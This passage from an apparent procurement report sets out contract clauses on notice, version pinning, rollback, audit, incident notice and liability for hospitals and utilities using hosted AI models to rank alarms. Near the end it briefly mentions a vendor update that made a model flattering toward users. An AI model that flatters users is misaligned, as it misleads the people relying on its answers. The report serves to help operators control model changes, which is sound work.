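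An operator can also approve a second model from another vendor in advance. The second model can use the same labelled test cases, so the extra work is mainly running the tests, holding simulator sessions and running the model in shadow for a period. The integrator has to repeat at least the frozen set whenever either model changes, and staff would have to learn two patterns of error. A hospital or control room that can work safely from the fixed-priority list for 19 days may reasonably decide it doesn't need a second model. It should decide this only after a trial lasting several shifts, because tiredness and staff shortages don't show up sooner.

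## Contract terms on notice, audit, pinning and rollback

An integrator can pin a model version, or return to an old one, only while the vendor keeps serving it. Only a contract can oblige the vendor to keep a version available, and most customers accept the vendor's standard contract.

### What the standard terms allow

Under its services agreement, OpenAI "may update the Services periodically". It has to email the customer only if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that reorders alarms would probably not qualify, because the service still returns a ranked list. If it did qualify, five business days would be enough to run the frozen test set but not to find another vendor. This wording is from the May 2025 edition. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an archived record of the terms,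 shows the same five-business-day limit in August 2026.

Unless the customer ends the agreement "for cause", it immediately owes the rest of any minimum spending it committed to. The agreement does not make clear whether leaving over an update counts as "for cause".

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no clause on changes to a model. Anthropic can end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, which is half the notice it gives before retiring a model. It can suspend access if providing the service becomes illegal or materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* dates the terms to 17 June 2025 and records no change up to 21 October 2026.

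The cloud hosts promise longer notice for their services. AWS gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a service, except in cases like an emergency or a legal claim. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud terms* summarises a similar 12-month commitment from Google. But AWS retires some models on its Bedrock service with 45 days' notice, so the 12-month commitment evidently covers the service as a whole, not each model in it.

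Preview versions come with almost no contractual protection. Google Cloud excludes them from its deprecation policy, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for them at $1,000. An operator should never let an integrator use a preview version for live alarms.

A hospital's use of a model may also breach the vendor's terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They also forbid ChatGPT for Healthcare customers from using it to analyse signals such as heart-rhythm traces. The alarm-ranking assistant reads alarm text, not traces, but nurses use its ranking to decide whom to treat first. An integrator should get written permission for that use before negotiating anything else. Otherwise, the vendor could answer any complaint by pointing to the customer's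 own breach.

One standard term that helps the customer is OpenAI's warranty that its services will conform in all material respects to its documentation. If the documentation describes a dated snapshot as fixed, the customer can argue that changing the snapshot without notice breaches the warranty. This argument depends on documentation that OpenAI writes and can revise.

### What the US government obtained

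Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of the terms customers obtain. One exception is the OpenAI agreement approved on 30 April 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government.

| Subject | Standard OpenAI terms | Terms approved by the GSA |
|---|---|---|
| Update that materially reduces the service | Notice by email, then a right to leave | No effect until a government representative consents |
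| Discontinued service | No refund clause for discontinuation | Refund of unused fees |
| Suspension for breaking OpenAI's rules | OpenAI may suspend the whole service | Subject to the government's disputes procedure |
| Service during a dispute | No duty to continue | OpenAI must keep performing |
| Injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence | Capped at 12 months' fees | Not capped |
| Claims against OpenAI over the customer's application | Customer pays | Clause deleted |

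In the first row, the vendor agrees to get the customer's consent before applying an update, but only if the update causes a "material reduction". A new model that is better on average but worse at ranking alarms would therefore not need consent. The modifications clause gives the government no right to keep a version or return to an earlier one, and the audit clause provides only one report a year. OpenAI also warns government customers that new features may arrive late in their separate, security-approved environment. The delay is a drawback for most buyers, but an alarm assistant would benefit from slower change.

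The government is an exceptionally large customer, and many of these terms exist because procurement law requires them. A single hospital could not expect the same terms, but it can show the text to its integrator as evidence that OpenAI has accepted such wording.

### Defining a change

Every other clause depends on what the contract counts as a change. Words such as "material" let the vendor decide which updates qualify, and the vendor does not know which alarms matter.

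A contract can define a change by its cause, as any modification by the vendor or its subcontractors to the weights, numerical precision, inference software, type of chip, system prompt, filters, routing, default settings or programming interface. The modification would count whether or not the vendor expects the output to differ. A large vendor adjusts some of these layers constantly, so it would either refuse the term or send so many notices that nobody would read them.

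The alternative is to define a change by its effect. The parties agree on a set of test requests and a statistical test, and a change has occurred when the model's answers differ from the stored ones by more than the test allows. This definition also covers accidents the vendor could not have announced, such as a compiler fault. But it covers only the behavior that the test requests exercise. A filter that blocks messages about drug overdoses would go unnoticed if no test request mentioned one.

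The parties also have to allow for false alarms. If they run the test daily and an unchanged service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each run, it will fail about once every 2.7 years. Requiring a second failed run the same day makes a false finding very unlikely.

A workable contract defines changes to the weights, system prompt and filters, which are less frequent, by their cause, and all other changes by their effect. The vendor then has to record which of its deployments affect which model, but has to disclose only the date and layer of each change. The integrator can check this record from outside with the detection tests described earlier. If the vendor refuses any definition, the integrator can at least name the snapshot and configuration in its purchase specification, as device makers do under their quality standard.

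### Notice and time to test

A notice period is useful only if it is long enough to run the tests the change requires. The periods below are based on the testing times estimated earlier.

| What the vendor changes | Notice to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, precision or inference software | 10 working days | One or two days of testing, plus time to schedule it |
| System prompt or filter | 30 days | About a week of testing, plus time to correct the integrator's own prompt |
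| Weights | 90 days | Up to 63 days of revalidation, with 27 in reserve |
| Retirement of a version | 180 days | 63 days of revalidation and a 90-day FDA review, with 27 in reserve |

The new version has to be available throughout the notice period, under the same account and settings as live traffic. Otherwise, the operator cannot use even a 90-day notice period to test it.

This clause costs the vendor money because many changes to the serving software make answers cheaper to produce, and the notice period delays the savings. The vendor also has to run two versions side by side. But under its *Data processing addendum*, OpenAI already announces each new subcontractor that will process customers' data and gives customers 30 days to object. An integrator could propose the same procedure for model changes.

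Notices can also fail to reach anyone. OpenAI may send them to the email address on the customer's account, and they count as given when sent. If that address belongs to an engineer who left the integrator last year, OpenAI has met its duty even though nobody has learned of the change. The contract should name two monitored addresses and require an acknowledgement.

To check compliance with the notice clause, the integrator compares the notices it received with the changes its own tests found. If the tests confirmed four changes in a year but the vendor sent only one notice, either the vendor broke the clause or the clause defines a change too narrowly. Without a notice clause, the integrator has to check the vendor's changelog and retirement list every day, which a simple program can do.

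### Pinning for a stated term

A pinning clause should name the snapshot, list the layers that stay fixed with it, and set the earliest date the vendor may retire it. Eighteen months would match what Microsoft normally sets for models on Azure. The clause should also fix the price, since the vendor could otherwise force the customer off the snapshot by raising it.

A termination clause can defeat all of these protections. If the vendor may end the whole contract with 30 days' notice, as Anthropic may, an 18-month pin guarantees only 30 days of access. The integrator therefore has to exclude termination for convenience while the pin lasts. OpenAI's standard agreement gives neither side such a right, although it permits suspension on several grounds.

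Pinning takes up the vendor's computing capacity. If each customer used the assistant as much as estimated earlier, nearly fifty would have to share a version to fill one reserved unit of Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, even before allowing for surges in use when many alarms go off at once. Operators could reduce the capacity needed by coordinating their requests. If the members of a hospital association or a group of utilities all asked for the same snapshot for the same 18 months, the vendor would have to keep one old version running instead of dozens.

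The integrator can check that a pinned model hasn't changed by running the same external tests it uses to detect silent updates. If a vendor won't commit to keeping the pinned version available until a set date, an open-weight model gives the same protection, but the integrator has to pay to run it.

### Rollback within a stated time

Rollback clauses differ depending on who made the switch. If the integrator moved to a new snapshot, it can switch back itself, provided the old one still runs. It only needs the vendor to keep both versions available for a period after each switch, for example 90 days. This costs the vendor little more than the notice period already does.

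Only the vendor can reverse a silent update, so the rollback clause needs a time limit, a telephone number that someone answers at night, and a definition of what the vendor must restore. If that definition covers only the model weights, the vendor could comply while leaving a new filter in place. A vendor might agree to a four-hour limit, but 24 hours is more believable, since OpenAI needed about that long to reverse its April 2025 update despite strong incentives to hurry.

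The operator can test the rollback clause with a drill twice a year. The integrator requests the previous version and times how long it takes for the sentinel questions to give the old results again. A vendor that serves thousands of customers from shared machines will probably refuse to take part, because it can't restore an old version for one customer without reserving machines. The operator can instead contract with the integrator to keep the old alarm display installed and let staff turn off the assistant. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to specify when AI features can be disabled and to keep that control themselves.

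### Audit rights

An audit clause can give access to documents, outside auditors' reports, logs, the premises, or the service itself for testing. These kinds of access differ greatly in how useful they are for change control.

OpenAI provides its latest independent audit report once a year on written request, and Anthropic offers customers reports such as SOC 2 Type II through an online compliance centre. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company followed its own controls over a period of months. The criteria include how the company authorises and tests software changes, so an integrator should ask whether the audit covers new models, system prompts and filters. If it does, the auditor might find an edit that skipped review, as one did at xAI. But the report arrives months later, and confirming that a change had the right approvals does not test whether it affected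 alarms.

Logs are more useful. The clause should require the vendor to attach to each answer an identifier for the exact weights and configuration, and to keep the record for as long as an accident investigation might need it. This takes little storage. The customer still relies on the vendor to report the identifier truthfully, but the vendor's engineers would have to falsify it deliberately, which would breach the contract.

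Permission to test is even easier for a vendor to grant, and it lets the customer enforce the other clauses. OpenAI forbids customers from trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services, and Anthropic forbids reverse engineering. A test that infers a drop in numerical precision from the outputs arguably does both. One sentence allowing the customer to test for changes and keep the results would remove the doubt. The contract should also require the vendor to serve test requests exactly as it serves live ones.

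On-site inspection is the least useful form of audit, because an inspector in a data centre could not tell by looking at the machines which model weights they held.

### Shared servers, trade secrets and long chains

Vendors have real reasons to resist inspection. The machines that rank one hospital's alarms also process other customers' confidential requests, which an inspector might see. Weights, filter rules and system prompts are trade secrets, and a detailed description of a filter would help people bypass it.

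An independent auditor can avoid both problems by answering narrow questions. For example, the integrator asks whether the weights behind a snapshot changed between 1 March and 1 June. The auditor examines the vendor's deployment records under a confidentiality agreement and reports only yes or no. Several customers can share the cost of one auditor, which also spares the vendor repeated visits.

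The chain of companies is a harder problem. The hospital has a contract with the integrator, the integrator may have one with a cloud host, and the host has one with the vendor. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives no rights to anyone who is not a party, so the hospital cannot enforce a notice clause that the integrator negotiated. The hospital may not even see the vendor's audit reports. OpenAI treats them as confidential, and a customer may share them with its own staff, affiliates, contractors and agents, but not with its own customers. The integrator needs permission to show them to operators and regulators.

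Buying a model through a cloud host can add contract terms without removing any of the vendor's. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, some models come with the seller's own licence as well as Amazon's. AWS sets no minimum lifetime for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock. It follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, so an integrator would still be subject to those exceptions if it switched to Amazon.

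Each contract therefore has to repeat the duties in the one above it and allow time for passing notices on. Suppose the vendor gives the integrator 60 days' notice, the integrator takes five days to forward it, and the hospital's contract promises 90 days. The hospital receives 55 days' notice, and the integrator is in breach through no act of its own. An integrator should promise no more than the vendor has promised it, and an operator should ask to see the vendor's clause before relying on the integrator's.

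Some contract duties already pass from vendor to customer to user, but they favour the vendor. Anthropic requires its customers to tell their users to check factual statements in the output before relying on them. A nurse with 30 alarms in ten minutes doesn't have time to check them.

### Incident notice

Incident clauses usually cover breaches of security or personal data, but the alarm assistant needs one that also covers any fault that could have altered its answers. The notice should give the start and end times, the affected models and regions, the share of requests affected, and, if possible, the identifiers of the customer's own affected requests. With these details, a hospital could review the lists that nurses actually saw instead of a month of records.

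A 24-hour limit is reasonable, but it can start only when the vendor discovers the fault. In August 2025 such a clause would not have helped Anthropic's customers for weeks, because Anthropic had not yet recognised the problem. The clause can shorten such delays by requiring the vendor to investigate when a customer reports a failed detection test, and to answer within, say, three working days. Chauvin and colleagues got no useful answer from the four providers whose responses they described, so an integrator whose contract lacks this requirement should not expect one.

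The integrator can compare the notices with its own detection tests and the vendor's public status page. Complying with the clause takes vendor staff time and causes the vendor some embarrassment. The clause is most likely to fail because the vendor waits until it is certain before giving notice, so the contract should allow a short first notice with the details to follow.

### Continuity, escrow and exit

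A customer may have to leave because the vendor fails, is sold, retires the model or updates it in a way the customer can't accept. Anthropic's standard terms let it transfer the contract to a buyer of its business without asking the customer, but the government's agreement with OpenAI requires the customer's approval for a transfer. Private customers should ask for at least a right to leave without penalty after a change of owner.

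The exit clause should keep the service running on the same model version for a transition period. Six months would allow time to choose a replacement, test it for up to nine weeks and obtain any approval. The clause should also cover records, because deletion after the contract ends could destroy logs that investigators of an earlier accident need. OpenAI, for example, deletes customer content within 30 days after an agreement ends, unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. The integrator should also export its prompts, test results and logs regularly, since a vendor in bankruptcy may not answer requests for them.

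These terms place little burden on the vendor until someone uses them. An integrator can check that it is able to switch vendors by running the frozen test set on another vendor's model once a year. Requiring the vendor to put its model weights in escrow is a much larger demand, and a pre-approved open-weight model provides a fallback sooner.

### Credits, liability and indemnity

Service credits are discounts for poor service, and they normally depend on availability. A service that answers every request is fully available even if its lists are badly ordered, so bad ordering alone would not normally earn a credit. A credit for a silent change would need the effect-based definition above, and it would be small. At the earlier estimate of $12,400 a year for 500 lists a day, a 10% credit for one month is about $103. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes AWS's promise to give 90 days' notice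 before worsening a service-level agreement, so the credits can also change.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their liability to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, so a fatal delay caused by an unannounced update would expose the vendor to about $12,400. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An integrator could ask for a separate, higher cap that applies only to unannounced changes. The vendor could avoid this extra liability by giving notice.

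An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that other people bring. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not injury claims. OpenAI's standard agreement also makes the customer pay for claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's application. If a patient's family sued OpenAI over a bad ranking, OpenAI could demand that the integrator cover the damages and legal costs, even if OpenAI's update had caused the error. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims over the customer's inputs and the customer's violations of Anthropic's rules. The integrator should exclude from its indemnity any claims that result from a change the vendor did not announce.

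Vendors can fairly object that they charge a few cents per alarm list and do not know that the answer decides who gets help first, so they could not insure the risk at that price. A liability cap several times higher, in return for a higher fee, is a more realistic request than unlimited liability. If the vendor refuses that too, the integrator has to carry insurance, and the operator should ask to see the policy.

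### Published models

The guidance from CISA and its partners gives plant owners the most specific recommendations on AI. It advises them to require explicit details of AI features and a bill of materials (a list of a product's software components), and to ask whether a product can run on the premises or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. It also recommends incident response and audit clauses in cloud contracts. It does not recommend version pinning or rollback to an earlier model.

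Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, directs US federal agencies to seek continued testing, protection against dependence on one vendor, and notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product under contract. A new version of an existing model may not count as a new feature. In March 2026, the GSA proposed a general AI clause that would license AI systems to the government for any lawful use.

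The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, are voluntary and written for public buyers, which include many European hospitals. They turn the AI Act's requirements on documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy into duties the supplier owes the buyer, and provide for audits. Buyers attach them to a main contract, which must still cover payment and liability.

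The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes furthest. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Contracts for technology that supports a critical function must include measurable performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, a transition period on exit, and rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its regulators. Where inspection would affect other customers' rights, as it can on shared servers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

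DORA does not cover hospitals, airlines or utilities. But a vendor that supplies European banks with critical services has to accept such terms, so operators in other sectors can ask for the same wording. An operator could then include the model's accuracy at ranking alarms in the performance targets.

The Edison Electric Institute, the US utilities' trade association, publishes template contract clauses built around the six subjects of CIP-013, such as incident notice and remote access. The clauses address software security and do not cover an AI model that remains secure but gives different answers after an update.

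| Model | Force | Strongest on | Pinning and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary | Transparency and the power to switch AI off | None |
| M-25-22 | Binding on US federal agencies | Notice of new features and avoiding lock-in | None |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary, for public buyers | Documentation, logs and audit | Left to the main contract |
| DORA | Mandatory for EU financial firms | Audit, exit and performance targets | None |
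| Utility procurement language | Voluntary | Security incidents and vulnerabilities | None for hosted models |

An operator that copied any of these would still have to write its own pinning and rollback clauses.

### The case against frozen versions

Vendors argue that frozen versions delay safety fixes. When a vendor finds that a model can be tricked into harmful behaviour, it wants to correct every copy at once, but it has to track each pinned customer as an exception. A vendor with 20 old versions in service must monitor and patch each one. Those versions also occupy chips that it could use for models more customers want.

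The argument is strong for products open to the public but weaker for an alarm assistant, which receives text from monitors and relays, not from strangers trying to misuse it. Updates also cause some of the harm that vendors want to fix quickly. A customer pinned to the previous version in April 2025 would not have received the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The two sides can agree to let the vendor change a pinned version without notice, but only to stop a specific, serious flaw. The vendor must then tell the customer within 24 hours which layer it changed, and the customer may end the contract without paying the rest of its commitment. A customer that can show the flaw cannot be triggered in its product may ask to keep the old version until it finishes its tests. The vendor must give a written reason each time it uses this exception, because it could otherwise describe any update as a safety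 fix.

### When the vendor's influence is the risk

A US federal appeals court considered the opposite concern in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

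In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon feared that a vendor with objections might interfere on purpose, while a hospital mostly has to worry about routine updates. Anthropic denied that it could alter or shut off a model already running in the military's systems. The ruling makes a vendor's power to change a model after delivery a legitimate ground for rejecting that vendor, at least in defence, though it concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier and sets no contract terms. Vendors want to keep the power to change models so they can make safety fixes. Utilities that serve military bases may face this conflict first. They can address it by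 running the model on their own machines and letting the vendor update it only after they approve the new version.

### Which terms to ask for first

A small operator, such as a single hospital or a rural electric cooperative, usually negotiates only with its integrator, while a large one, such as a national hospital group, can often negotiate directly with the vendor or host. Their priorities differ because a clause is of little use if nobody will sign it or the operator cannot check it.

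| Priority | Small operator | Large operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pinning to a dated snapshot | Definition of change covering the serving stack |
| 2 | Notice, forwarded by the integrator | Notice with a test period |
| 3 | Permission to run stored alarm lists through the product | Pinning for a stated term, with no termination for convenience |
| 4 | Incident notice | Logs, test access and a shared auditor |
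| 5 | Exit without penalty, with all records | Rollback within a stated time, with drills |
| 6 | Definition of change | Incident notice |
| 7 | Rollback within a stated time | Exit, with the service continuing for six months |
| 8 | Credits and higher liability | Higher liability for unannounced changes, then escrow |

For a small operator, pinning ranks first because the integrator can do it on standard terms by using a dated model name. Notice ranks second because the integrator only has to forward what the vendor already sends. Testing ranks third because it is the operator's only independent check on pinning and notice. A full definition of change ranks lower, although it would be more valuable than some of the terms above it, because the integrator cannot promise what the vendor has not accepted. Timed rollback ranks low for the same reason, and because the fixed-priority list covers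 most of the need.

A large operator should first negotiate a definition of "change" that covers more than the model's weights, which it can obtain. Without that definition, notice, pinning and rollback clauses would miss faults like those at Anthropic in 2025. It should then use its remaining bargaining power on terms that prevent harm before terms that compensate for it. Higher liability is still worth seeking, since a vendor that would owe millions for an unannounced change has a reason to announce it. Escrow should come last for almost every operator. The exception is one that cannot work safely without the assistant, and it should not have built the assistant on a hosted model.
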